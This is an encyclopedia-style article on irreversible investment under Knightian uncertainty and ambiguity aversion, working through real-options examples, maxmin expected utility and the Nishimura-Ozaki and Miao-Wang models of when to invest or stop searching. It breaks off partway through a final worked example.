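# Irreversible investment under Knightian uncertainty and ambiguity aversion

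## Waiting before an irreversible choice, with known and unknown probabilities

Irreversible investment under Knightian uncertainty is a topic in economics and decision theory. It concerns a person or firm deciding whether and when to make a costly investment that cannot be undone, when they cannot assign a single probability to the events on which its success depends. The usual example is a company deciding whether to build a specialised factory.

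Research on this topic combines the theory of irreversible investment with the study of Knightian uncertainty. The theory of irreversible investment, also called real options theory, grew in the 1980s out of the mathematics of pricing financial options, and it assumes that the probabilities of future outcomes are known. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where numerical probabilities are available, from "uncertainty", where they are not. Most economists now call Knight's uncertainty ambiguity, meaning that no single known probability distribution describes what may happen.

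In the theory of irreversible investment, more risk normally makes waiting more attractive. Economists disagree about the effect of ambiguity. In some models a firm that dislikes ambiguity waits longer, and in others it acts sooner. Some theorists hold that a rational decision maker should settle on one probability even when the evidence is imprecise, so that imprecision matters only through what the firm can learn by waiting. Understanding this disagreement requires first understanding the case of known probabilities.

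### Sunk costs and the freedom to wait

A sunk cost is money that the spender cannot get back by changing course. Pindyck's (1990) survey, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the plant's resale value falls too, and selling it to another steelmaker recovers little. Spending on advertising is also sunk, because it is of no use to any other firm. Even office computers and trucks, which many businesses could use, resell well below their purchase price because buyers suspect that the ones for sale are the bad ones. Institutions can also make spending hard to recover. Capital controls may trap an investor's money in a country, and the costs of hiring, training and firing make investment in a new workforce partly irreversible.

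Under the usual investment rule, a firm should invest in a project if its net present value (NPV), the expected returns discounted to the present minus the cost, is positive. The rule still works for an irreversible project if the firm must build today or never. But if the firm could also build next year, it has to choose between building now and building then, and a positive NPV shows only that building today is better than never building.

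McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging the canal would permanently damage the ecology, but the government could wait and still dig it later. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost use of the park, by some definite margin.

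A firm that waits a year loses that year's profits, and a competitor may enter in the meantime. When a patent is about to expire, or the market has room for only one producer, delay may cost so much that the ordinary NPV rule is still right.

### A factory in two periods

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) uses a two-period example adapted from the 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs I. It earns π₀ this year, and next year it earns πb in a boom or πs in a slump, where I lies between πs and πb. The probability of a boom is p and the interest rate is r.

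Suppose that the factory costs 100, earns 20 this year, and next year earns 180 or 60 with equal chances. Interest is 10%, and the factory earns nothing after next year. If the firm builds now, it can expect

20 − 100 + (½ × 180 + ½ × 60) / 1.1 = 29.1.

If it waits, it will build next year only in a boom. In a slump it would be paying 100 for a profit of 60, so it stays out and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

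½ × (180 − 100) / 1.1 = 36.4.

The factory passes the NPV test comfortably, and yet a firm that builds today throws away 7.3.

That figure has three parts. By waiting, the firm gives up this year's profit of 20. If the boom comes, it pays the 100 a year later, which saves 9.1 in today's money. If the slump comes, it avoids spending 100 on a factory whose remaining profit is worth only 54.5 today, which saves 45.5. Weighting each saving by one half gives a total of 27.3, and subtracting the lost profit of 20 leaves 7.3.

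Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the right not to build, and very little from the delay itself. If the firm could postpone construction but had to commit today to building next year regardless, it would expect 120 − 100 = 20 next year, worth 18.2 now, and building at once would be better.

The size of the boom plays no part in the timing. Nishimura and Ozaki write the condition for waiting as

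π₀ − (1 − p/(1 + r)) I + (1 − p) πs/(1 + r) < 0,

and πb does not appear in it. The firm collects the boom profit whether it has built early or late, so raising that profit from 180 to 500 adds the same amount to both strategies. What counts is how bad the slump is, how likely it is, and how much the firm forgoes this year.

If next year's profit is instead 200 or 40, still with equal chances, the project is riskier but the average profit is still 120. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. Building now is still worth 29.1, but waiting is now worth ½ × (200 − 100) / 1.1 = 45.5. The firm that waits gains the extra 20 in the boom and loses nothing in the slump, because it would not build at a profit of either 40 or 60. The advantage of waiting therefore rises from 7.3 to 16.4.

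The firm that has waited receives the larger of π₁ − I and zero, where π₁ is next year's profit. This payoff is a convex function of profit (its graph is flat and then bends upward), so spreading profit out around the same mean never lowers the average payoff, though it may leave it unchanged. For example, if next year's profit were 110 or 130, the firm would build in either state, and a slightly wider spread would add nothing to the value of waiting.

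When the slump profit is 60, the factory would have to earn 27.3 this year for the firm to stop waiting. With the wider spread, it would have to earn 36.4. The added risk makes the opportunity more valuable but also makes the firm slower to invest.

### The general result about risk

The two-period example leaves out the question of how long to wait. McDonald and Siegel answer it with a model in continuous time. Write W for the present value of the finished project. It moves at random according to

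dW = αW dt + σW dz,

where α is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility, and dz is a small random shock with mean zero. The firm observes W at every moment and may pay a fixed cost I to obtain it. The opportunity never expires.

Because the problem looks the same at every date, the best plan is to invest the first time that W reaches some level C. The firm then receives C − I. It does not know when that will happen, but it can calculate the average discount on a payment that arrives when W first climbs to C. That discount is (W/C)^b, where b is the positive root of

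½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = ρ,

and ρ is the discount rate, which must exceed α. So the firm chooses C to make (C − I)(W/C)^b as large as possible. A higher C brings a bigger payoff, but later and less surely. The best balance is at

W* = I × b/(b − 1).

It is optimal to invest once the project's value W reaches the threshold W*. Since b is greater than 1, W* is above the cost I, so it is never optimal to invest when the project's value only equals its cost. Below the threshold, the opportunity to invest is worth (W* − I)(W/W*)^b.

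Higher volatility lowers b, which raises both the threshold and the value of the opportunity. If α is zero and the variance σ² equals the interest rate, b is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With both at 2%, the right to pay 1 for a project worth 1 is worth 0.25, although investing at once would yield no net gain. Raising the variance to 0.04, the figure McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market, increases the value of this right to 0.34 and the threshold to about 2.6 times the cost. They find that it can be optimal to demand a margin of up to 20% even when a project's value falls by an average of a quarter each year. The journal version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), also reports the factor of two for parameter values they consider reasonable.

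Dixit and Pindyck's textbook connected such results to the general theory of investment. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, summarise the standard view that a mean-preserving spread raises the value of an option and delays its exercise. Pindyck thinks that oil companies behaved this way in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and seemed harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while they cut spending on development. He offers this as an illustration and does not test it. Lower prices alone could explain the cut in development, but they would not explain the high bids for leases.

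The result also depends on what else changes along with the risk. McDonald and Siegel prove it for risk-neutral investors, who care only about expected returns. If investors dislike risk and the project rises and falls with the market, a higher variance makes them demand a higher return, which can lower the value of the opportunity. This exception disappears in Pindyck's version because he instead holds fixed the gap between the return that investors require and the project's growth rate. That gap is the cost of delay, much like the dividend that an option holder misses by not owning the stock. The claim that more risk means more waiting is therefore safest when the cost of delay is held fixed, but an event that makes a real project riskier may well change that cost too.

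### When the odds are unknown

So far the firm has known the probability of a boom, or W's growth rate and volatility. Knight thought that numerical probabilities do not apply when the decision maker lacks statistics on the relevant events, when nobody can calculate the odds from first principles, when the events are unique, or when the decision is important and will not recur. A large irreversible investment can easily meet several of these conditions.

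Sceptics replied that people do bet on unique events, and that their bets reveal how likely they think those events are. The statistician Leonard Savage formalised this argument in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility with one subjective probability for each event. On this view, a firm without statistics still has a subjective probability of a boom and can use it in the factory calculation as before.

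Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a choice in which many reasonable people violate Savage's axioms and, on reflection, do not wish to correct themselves. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. People are typically indifferent between the colours within either urn, but for each colour, most would rather bet on drawing it from Urn II than from Urn I.

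No probability can account for both preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on red from Urn II must think that red has a chance below one half in Urn I, and preferring black from Urn II implies the same about black. Both chances cannot be below one half, because they must add up to one. Suspecting that Urn I holds few red balls does not explain the preferences either, because people who suspected this should be eager to bet on black from it.

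Ellsberg acknowledged that he had collected his large number of answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he reported that a small minority preferred the unknown urn. He also cited an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman, whose results agreed with his. The majority's preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is now called ambiguity aversion.

A rule for choosing under ambiguity must say what takes the place of the single probability. In the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, it is a set of priors: all the probability distributions that the decision maker regards as possible. The value of an option f is

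J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C },

where C is the set of priors and u is the utility of each outcome. In words, take each distribution in the set, work out the expected utility of the option under it, and keep the lowest figure. Then choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. This is the maxmin rule. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

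Gilboa and Schmeidler derive maxmin expected utility from axioms about preferences, most of them familiar. Uncertainty aversion, one of the less familiar, requires that someone who is indifferent between two gambles never dislike a mixture of them, since a mixture can serve as a hedge. Certainty-independence, which their paper introduced, requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third gamble, and people violate that stronger requirement when they bet on Ellsberg's urns.

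Suppose a risk-neutral person who follows this rule thinks the chance of red in Urn I is between 0.4 and 0.6. A $100 bet on red is worth $40 to them, because the worst case is a 0.4 chance of red. A $100 bet on black is also worth $40, because the worst case is then a 0.6 chance of red. Either bet on Urn II is worth $50, so the person prefers Urn II for both colours, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. But holding both Urn I bets on the same draw is worth $100, because one of them is certain to pay. The rule therefore has to be applied to an option as a whole. Valuing its parts separately can give the wrong total, because each part may have a different worst case.

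A wide set of priors can mean that a person knows very little, or that they know a fair amount and are very cautious about the rest. Miao and Wang say that the set in their model captures both the degree of ambiguity and the aversion to it. That makes it hard to tell from a firm's behaviour alone whether it lacks information or is very cautious.

Models need some way to generate the set, and a common one is ε-contamination. It starts from a reference distribution P₀ and admits every distribution of the form

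(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where Q may be any distribution at all and ε is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One can think of a forecaster who trusts the reference distribution with weight 1 − ε and has no idea what to believe with the remaining weight. Under the maxmin rule an option is then worth 1 − ε times its expected utility under P₀, plus ε times the utility of its worst possible outcome. For a bet on Urn I, with a reference chance of one half and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0 = $40, the same figure as before, because the set again runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

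Nishimura and Ozaki define ε in two ways. In their two-state example, the set runs from ½ − ε to ½ + ε, so the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 has ε = 0.1. Under their general definition, given in a footnote, the same interval has ε = 0.2. The general definition applies from here on. Models in continuous time mostly need a different set, κ-ignorance, in which the uncertain quantity is the growth rate.

Larry Epstein and Tan Wang (1994) extended the maxmin rule to problems that run over several dates, such as investment, by applying it one step ahead. A position's value today is today's payoff plus the discounted expected value of tomorrow's position, calculated with the next-period probabilities that make that expected value lowest. Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) supplied the axioms for this procedure, which ensures that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps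 are due.

### Four quantities behind "the value of waiting"

Writers on investment use "the value of waiting" loosely, and at least four quantities are either meant by it or closely related to it. The table defines them and gives their size in the factory example, before and after the increase in risk.

| Quantity | Definition | Next year 180 or 60 | Next year 200 or 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the opportunity, V | What the right to invest now or later is worth | 36.4 | 45.5 |
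| Gain over investing now | V minus the NPV of investing at once | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Option premium | V minus the larger of that NPV and zero | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Threshold | The level of this year's profit at which investing at once becomes optimal | 27.3 | 36.4 |

The gain over investing now and the option premium are equal here only because the factory has a positive NPV. If profits are again 180 or 60 and the factory costs 140, building today would lose 10.9, while waiting is worth 18.2. The gain over investing now is then 29.1, but the option premium is only 18.2, because a firm without the option to wait would not build. Waiting is optimal whenever the gain over investing now is positive. The option premium is the most the firm should pay to be able to decide later rather than once and for all today.

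Pindyck calculates a premium of this kind for a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now and will sell for either $150 or $50 from next year on. Building at once is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386, so he puts the value of flexibility at $86. McDonald and Siegel's 0.25 is for a project with an NPV of zero, where V, the gain and the premium are equal, so they did not need to distinguish between them.

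Terminology starts to cause confusion once ambiguity is introduced. Nishimura and Ozaki distinguish the value of the investment opportunity from the "value of waiting", the advantage of postponing over investing now. Miao and Wang (2004), in a January draft of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, write that waiting "will have less value" for someone averse to ambiguity, but they prove that V, the value of the opportunity, is lower. Readers who equate the two phrases will see a disagreement about value, although the phrases refer to different quantities. There is also a real dispute about timing, but it can't be identified until these quantities are separated.

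The threshold can be measured in this year's profit, as in the table, or in the present value of the finished project, as in McDonald and Siegel's model. While the probabilities stay fixed, it is easy to convert one into the other. But if the firm becomes less sure of the probabilities, it may assign a lower value to a project with the same current profit, so the two thresholds need not rise and fall together.

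In the factory example, more risk raised all four quantities because it increased the value of waiting without changing the value of building now. Ambiguity can reduce both values. V then falls, and the gain over investing now rises if the value of building now drops more, or falls if the value of waiting drops more.

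## The case that ambiguity delays investment

Nishimura and Ozaki argue that ambiguity lowers the value of building now more than the value of waiting, so a firm that dislikes ambiguity waits longer. They show this for the two-period factory and then for a project whose profit changes continuously. In both models, ambiguity also makes the opportunity to invest less valuable, so readers can easily mistake the result for the opposite one, that ambiguity speeds up investment.

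### The factory when the chance of a boom is unknown

Take the factory that costs 100, earns 20 this year, and next year earns 180 in a boom or 60 in a slump. The firm no longer knows that the chance of a boom is one half. It thinks the chance lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and it follows the maxmin rule. A boom is good news whether the firm has already built or is still waiting, so both strategies have their lowest expected value when the chance is 0.4. Building now is worth

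20 − 100 + (0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 60) / 1.1 = 18.2,

and waiting is worth

0.4 × (180 − 100) / 1.1 = 29.1.

When the firm knew that the chance was one half, building now was worth 29.1 and waiting was worth 36.4. Ambiguity reduces the value of building now by 10.9 but the value of waiting by only 7.3, so the advantage of waiting rises from 7.3 to 10.9. The factory would have to earn 30.9 this year, up from 27.3, for the firm to stop waiting.

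Building now loses more than waiting when a boom becomes less likely, because it exposes the firm to the whole difference between boom and slump. A firm that has built earns 120 more in a boom than in a slump. A firm that has waited ends up with 80 in a boom and nothing in a slump. In a slump it leaves the factory unbuilt, so doubts about the factory do not reduce its payoff there. If the chance of a boom falls by ten percentage points, the average payoff next year falls by 12 for the firm that has built and by 8 for the firm that has waited.

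The savings from waiting lead to the same figure. The ambiguity-averse firm weights the 9.1 it saves in a boom by 0.4 and the 45.5 it saves in a slump by 0.6, instead of weighting each by one half. This raises the average saving from 27.3 to 30.9, while the profit lost by waiting is still 20.

Under ambiguity, p in Nishimura and Ozaki's general condition for waiting becomes the lowest chance of a boom that the firm considers possible. A lower chance makes the condition easier to meet, because the factory costs more than it would earn in a slump. Ambiguity delays the factory only if, in at least one state, the firm would regret having built it. If the firm would build even in a slump, ambiguity doesn't affect the timing. For example, if next year's profit is either 130 or 110, lowering the chance of a boom from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the value of both building now and waiting by 1.8, so the difference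 between them stays the same.

In the example so far, the option premium has risen along with the gain over investing now, but the two move in opposite directions if the factory costs 140. With a chance between 0.4 and 0.6, building now is worth −21.8 and waiting is worth 14.5. The gain over investing now rises from 29.1 to 36.4, while the option premium falls from 18.2 to 14.5. The premium falls because building today would lose money, which makes the premium equal to the whole value of the opportunity, and ambiguity has reduced that value.

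The premium can rise and then fall as ambiguity grows. At a cost of 100, it rises until the lowest chance the firm considers drops to about 0.23, where building now is worth nothing, and then falls with V. The gain over investing now rises throughout.

### A project whose growth rate is unknown

In Nishimura and Ozaki's continuous model, a firm owns a patent and can pay I at any time to build a factory that uses it. The factory then earns a profit π that changes at random according to

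dπ = μπ dt + σπ dB,

where μ is the growth rate, σ is the volatility and dB is a small random shock. The firm is risk-neutral, so any caution it shows comes from ambiguity alone. With known probabilities and a patent that never expires, the finished project is worth W = π/(ρ − μ), the standard value of a growing stream of income at discount rate ρ. McDonald and Siegel's solution then applies, although Nishimura and Ozaki use different letters: their μ is McDonald and Siegel's growth rate α, and they write α for the root that appeared earlier as b.

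Now suppose that the firm does not fully trust this description, so it treats it as a reference distribution and considers others as well. Nishimura and Ozaki require all of these distributions to assign zero probability to the same events. Girsanov's theorem implies that they can then differ only in the growth rate of profit, not in its volatility. Anyone who watched profit continuously could calculate its volatility exactly from even a short stretch of its path. A distribution with a different volatility would therefore assign zero probability to a set of paths that has probability one under the reference distribution.

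Under one of the alternative distributions, profit follows

dπ = (μ − σθ)π dt + σπ dB^θ,

where θ measures the departure from the reference distribution at that moment, and dB^θ is the random shock as it appears to someone who holds the alternative belief. Nishimura and Ozaki let θ take any value between −κ and κ. This is κ-ignorance, which they adopt from work by Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein on asset prices. With a reference growth rate of 2%, a volatility of 20% and κ = 0.1, the firm thinks that profit may grow by anything from 0% to 4% a year. The rate may also change from one moment to the next. The range never narrows, however long the firm watches.

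Because the range is the same at every moment, the firm can combine any belief about the near future with any belief about what comes later. Economists call a set of priors with this property rectangular. With such a set, the firm can apply Epstein and Wang's rule one short step at a time and still find the worst case for the whole plan, so it has no reason to abandon the plan later.

Faster growth benefits both a firm that has built and one that is waiting. The worst case for both is thus θ = κ at every moment, which means a growth rate of μ − κσ. The finished project is worth

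W = π/(ρ − μ + κσ).

While the firm waits it earns no profit, and its only return is the change in V, the value of the opportunity. For waiting to be worthwhile, the lowest expected change in V over a short time dt must equal the interest ρV dt that the firm could have earned on the same value elsewhere. Written out, this condition is

½σ²W²V″ + (μ − κσ)WV′ − ρV = 0,

where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of V with respect to W. An opportunity to obtain a worthless project is itself worthless, so V must be zero when W is zero. The solution is then a constant times W^α, where α is the positive root of

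½σ²α(α − 1) + (μ − κσ)α = ρ.

Two conditions at the threshold W* complete the solution. V must equal W* − I there, because that is what the firm receives by investing. The slope of V must also equal 1, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Together they give the same threshold as in McDonald and Siegel's model,

W* = αI/(α − 1),

and the same formula for V below it, but with μ − κσ in place of the growth rate. The ambiguity-averse firm behaves exactly like a firm that is certain of the lowest growth rate in the range. Nishimura and Ozaki prove the value of the finished project for a patent that expires, and they assume that the relations between the variables carry over when the patent lasts forever.

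Ambiguity matters less when the patent is shorter. With a discount rate of 6% and the growth rates above, the worst case lowers the value of a project that lasts forever by a third. If the patent has twenty years left and the project earns nothing afterwards, the reduction is only 15%, because an error in the growth rate has less time to compound.

### Two thresholds that move in opposite directions

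Nishimura and Ozaki's Proposition 3 confirms McDonald and Siegel's result that more risk raises both the value of the opportunity, V, and W*, while the value of the finished project stays the same. Proposition 4 shows that more ambiguity, meaning a higher κ, lowers all three.

On its own, a lower W* suggests that the firm invests sooner. But W is the firm's own valuation of the project, and ambiguity lowers that too. A comparison of timing needs a quantity that does not depend on the firm's beliefs. Current profit is such a quantity, since two firms with different beliefs can see the same profit. Converted into profit, the threshold is

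π* = (ρ − μ + κσ)W*.

Nishimura and Ozaki report that π* rises with κ. One can check this by substituting the equation for α, which gives

π* = (ρ + ½σ²α)I.

A higher κ lowers the worst-case growth rate, which raises α, so π* must rise. If two firms watch the same profit and differ only in κ, the one with the higher κ never invests first.

The table compares a firm that knows the growth rate with one that faces ambiguity and one that faces more risk. In each case the discount rate is 6%, the reference growth rate is 2% and the project costs 1. Current profit is 0.05.

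| | Known growth rate (κ = 0, σ = 0.2) | Ambiguity (κ = 0.1, σ = 0.2) | More risk (κ = 0, σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the finished project, W | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| NPV of investing at once | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Value of the opportunity, V | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Gain over investing now | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Option premium | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Threshold in project value, W* | 2.37 | 1.77 | 3.15 |
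| Threshold in current profit, π* | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.126 |

Ambiguity lowers the project value at which the firm invests from 2.37 to 1.77, but raises the profit at which it invests from 0.095 to 0.106. The profit threshold rises because ambiguity reduces the project's value to the firm at any given profit by a third, but reduces the value the firm requires by only a quarter. Suppose profit climbs to 0.10. A firm that knows the growth rate values the project at 2.50, above its threshold of 2.37, and invests. The ambiguity-averse firm values the same project at 1.67, below its threshold of 1.77, and keeps waiting.

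The firm accepts a lower W* because it has less to gain by waiting in the worst case. The cost of delay, which is the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, rises from 4% to 6%. If the firm's valuation of the project depended only on current profit, this would make it invest sooner, but the firm is equally pessimistic about everything the project will earn after it invests.

To see how much waiting this adds, suppose profit starts at 0.05 and actually grows at the reference rate of 2%. Within twenty years, it has about a 48% chance of reaching 0.095 and about a 40% chance of reaching 0.106.

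### A smaller option premium and a longer wait

Whether the firm waits depends on how much it gains by waiting instead of investing now. At a profit of 0.05, ambiguity raises this gain from 0.20 to 0.30, even though it reduces the value of the opportunity from 0.45 to 0.14 and the option premium from 0.20 to 0.14. A study that used either the opportunity's value or the option premium to measure the value of waiting would find that ambiguity reduced it.

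A firm that postpones investment saves interest on the cost but gives up the profit it would have earned in the meantime. Lower expected growth reduces the profit it gives up but does not affect the interest it saves. At any level of profit where the firm is still waiting, more ambiguity therefore increases the gain from waiting rather than investing now.

Ambiguity can raise or lower the option premium, depending on the profit. At a profit of 0.08, investing at once has a positive NPV with or without ambiguity, and the premium rises from 0.02 to 0.07. At a profit of 0.05, the premium falls because ambiguity makes the NPV of investing at once negative. The alternative to waiting is then to give up the project, so the option to wait is worth only what the project might still earn.

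In the model, an ambiguity-averse firm invests later because it values the project less, even though the option to wait adds less to the profit it requires. A firm that had to invest now or never would break even at a profit of 0.04 if it knew the growth rate, and at 0.06 under ambiguity. A firm that can wait demands 0.095 if it knows the growth rate and 0.106 under ambiguity. Ambiguity therefore raises the break-even profit by 0.020 but the profit at which the firm invests by only 0.011, so the extra margin the firm demands because it can wait shrinks.

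Increasing risk instead, by raising the volatility to 0.3, also brings the gain over investing now to 0.30, but the opportunity is then worth 0.55 rather than 0.14. Two patent owners, one facing more risk and the other more ambiguity, could therefore be equally reluctant to invest at today's profit, yet the first would ask about four times as much to sell the patent. The first would also wait for a higher profit before investing, 0.126 rather than 0.106.

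Under κ-ignorance, risk and ambiguity are not fully separate. The range of growth rates extends κσ on either side of the reference rate, so higher volatility widens it even if κ stays the same. Nishimura and Ozaki point out that the value of the finished project then depends on volatility, although the firm is risk-neutral. With κ = 0.1, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the value of the finished project from 0.83 to 0.71. The value of the opportunity stays close to 0.14, whereas without ambiguity the same change raised it from 0.45 to 0.55. The profit threshold still rises, from 0.106 to 0.146. Raising σ without widening the range of growth rates requires lowering κ.

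### Why the result is easy to misread

In the introduction to the 2002 paper, Nishimura and Ozaki conclude that risk and ambiguity both "increase the value of waiting and make waiting more likely". The abstract omits timing and contrasts ambiguity, which lowers the value of the investment opportunity, with risk, which raises it. The abstract of the 2007 journal version makes the same contrast in almost the same words.

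Ambiguity makes the option to invest less valuable, but it also lowers the value of investing now. The fall in the option's value therefore does not imply that the firm should invest sooner, and neither does the fall in W* (Proposition 4).

Some models find that ambiguity hastens investment by lowering the threshold at which a firm invests. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, calls this lower threshold "widely reported" but limits the finding to projects that pay a fixed lump sum at the moment of investment. If a project instead pays a perpetual flow of profit, ambiguity may delay investment because it continues after the firm has invested, a result for which she cites Nishimura and Ozaki (2007). In her own model, the project pays a lump sum after a lag that follows the decision to invest. With enough ambiguity or a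 long enough lag, the threshold rises above the one for a firm with known probabilities and no lag.

Nishimura and Ozaki make a similar distinction between investment and their earlier model of job search, in which ambiguity shortens the wait. They argue that accepting a job ends a worker's uncertainty about the search, whereas building a factory exposes a firm to the uncertainty of running it.

### Adding capacity gradually

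So far the firm has made a single all-or-nothing investment, but many firms expand in steps that are each hard to reverse. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, study a firm that can add any amount of capacity at any time but can never sell any. Its profit depends on its capacity C and on an observable economic shock X, such as demand. X has a reference growth rate b and volatility σ, and the firm faces κ-ignorance about the growth rate.

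The worst case is harder to identify here. Strong demand raises profit but also leads the firm to spend more on capacity, so slow demand growth is not obviously the worst case. Ferrari and colleagues solve the problem assuming a growth rate of b − κσ, then show that no other distribution in the set gives a lower value under the resulting investment plan. The key step is showing that the firm's value never falls when X rises, even after the firm has paid for the extra capacity.

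The firm's best plan is to keep capacity at or above K × X, where K is a constant. When X reaches a new high and this minimum exceeds existing capacity, the firm adds just enough to meet it. When X falls, the firm adds nothing and keeps the surplus. More ambiguity lowers K, so the firm keeps less capacity for the same level of demand.

One case is easy to calculate. Let profit be 2√(XC), let capacity cost 1 per unit, and let capacity never wear out. The formula for K is then

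√K = (1/r) × γ/(γ + ½),

where r is the interest rate and γ is the positive root of

½σ²γ(γ + 1) − (b − κσ)γ = r.

With an interest rate of 10%, a growth rate of 2%, a volatility of 20% and κ = 0.1, K is 66.8 without ambiguity and 61.1 with it. The proof requires an interest rate above 8.5% for the other three values. A firm with a capacity of 100 would start to expand when X passes 1.50 if it knew the growth rate, but only when X passes 1.64 under ambiguity. Ambiguity delays each addition to capacity, just as it delayed the single investment in Nishimura and Ozaki's model. Delaney mentions another model of capacity choice and expansion, by Niu, Zhou and Zou, in which ambiguity also raises the investment threshold substantially. The payoff in that model also arrives as a flow.

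If the firm could sell capacity at the price it paid, it would hold 100 units for each unit of X, whatever the value of κ. It would compare today's extra profit from one more unit with the interest on its cost, both of which it can observe. The growth rate of demand would not affect this decision, so neither would ambiguity about that rate. In this model, ambiguity reduces investment only because the firm cannot reverse the investment.

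## The case that ambiguity hastens action

A worker who accepts a permanent job at a known wage no longer faces uncertainty, but a firm that builds a factory still does. When the payoff from acting is known, as it is for the worker, ambiguity makes waiting less attractive without changing the value of acting. A decision maker who dislikes ambiguity therefore acts sooner.

### A worker who does not know the wage distribution

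Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, ask whether an unemployed worker searches longer when the labour market becomes more uncertain. They find that more risk raises the reservation wage, the lowest wage the worker will accept, while more ambiguity lowers it. The journal version is Nishimura and Ozaki (2004), *Search and Knightian uncertainty*.

Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, restate the model in a simple form. The worker receives one wage offer w in each period. Accepting it means earning w in that period and every later one. Rejecting it means living on unemployment benefit c for the period and then receiving a new offer, with no chance to go back to the old one. If the worker knows the distribution of offers, the reservation wage R satisfies

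R − c = β/(1 − β) × E[max(w − R, 0)],

where β is the discount factor, the value today of 1 received next period. The left side is the income that the worker loses this period by rejecting an offer of R. The right side is the expected improvement in the next offer, which the worker would enjoy in every period from then on. An offer below R counts as no improvement, because the worker would reject it.

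Under ε-contamination, the worker trusts this distribution only with weight 1 − ε. In the worst case, the remaining weight ε falls entirely on offers the worker would reject. This multiplies the expected improvement by 1 − ε, so R falls.

Suppose that the benefit is 400, β is 0.9, and offers are equally likely to lie anywhere between 400 and 1,000. A worker who knows this accepts no less than 776. With ε = 0.2, the minimum falls to 756. If offers do follow the reference distribution, the average search shortens from 2.7 offers to 2.5. More risk has the opposite effect. If the worker knows that offers range from 300 to 1,100, with the same average of 700, the reservation wage rises to 825 and the average search lengthens to 2.9 offers.

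Nishimura and Ozaki's own model is more general. It represents the worker's beliefs with a capacity, a measure of likelihood in which the values for an event and its opposite may add up to less than one. Kishishita and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the maxmin rule when the worker is averse to ambiguity.

### When acting pays a known sum

Miao and Wang extend this reasoning to a general problem of when to act, which they published in 2011 after several drafts. In each period the decision maker observes a state x, such as the current wage offer or the value of a project, and either stops or continues. Stopping gives the termination payoff Ω(x) and ends the problem. Continuing gives π(x) this period and the same choice next period. The value of the opportunity V solves the Bellman equation

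V(x) = max { Ω(x), π(x) + β min ∫ V(x′) Q(dx′; x) },

where the minimum is over every distribution Q of next period's state x′ that the decision maker considers possible at x. The second expression in the braces is the continuation payoff. For an investor who pays I to receive a project worth x, Ω(x) is x − I and π(x) is zero. In the job-search model, Ω(x) is x/(1 − β), the value of earning x forever, and π(x) is c.

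The minimum appears only in the continuation payoff, because a decision maker who stops knows exactly what they will get. An investor would be in this position if a buyer had already agreed to buy the finished project at price x.

Miao and Wang's Proposition 3 compares an ambiguity-averse investor with one who is certain of a single distribution in the first investor's set of priors. According to the proposition, the ambiguity-averse investor values the opportunity no more than the other does and has a threshold no higher. Proposition 4 extends the comparison to two investors whose sets of priors are nested. The one with the larger set values the opportunity no more than the other does and has a threshold no higher.

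The proof that V is never above F uses repeated approximation, starting with any guess at V that is nowhere above F. The lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions cannot exceed the expected value under any one of them, so putting the guess into the right side of the Bellman equation produces a new guess that is also nowhere above F. The guesses converge to V as this step is repeated, so V cannot be above F either.

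In any state x where the person with a single distribution would stop, F(x) equals Ω(x). The ambiguity-averse person can also stop there and receive Ω(x), so V(x) is at least Ω(x). V(x) cannot exceed Ω(x), because V is no higher than F. V(x) therefore equals Ω(x), and stopping is optimal for the ambiguity-averse person too.

This argument would fail if the two people disagreed about Ω(x), the NPV of investing at once. They disagree in Nishimura and Ozaki's investment model because ambiguity lowers that NPV too. In Miao and Wang's baseline, the NPV stays the same, so any fall in V reduces the gain over investing now, V − Ω(x), by the same amount.

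### Investing after one rise instead of two

Miao and Wang illustrate the result with an investor who can pay 145 for a project whose value starts at 100. The value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, and the discount factor is 0.2. The investor can invest at the start, after one move or after two.

First suppose that the investor knows that a rise has a chance of one half. After two rises the project is worth 225, and investing yields 80. After any other pair of moves it is worth less than 145, so the investor stays out. After a single rise it is worth 150. Investing then yields 5, while waiting is worth

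0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8.

The investor waits for the second rise. At the start, the opportunity is worth 0.2 × ½ × 8 = 0.8.

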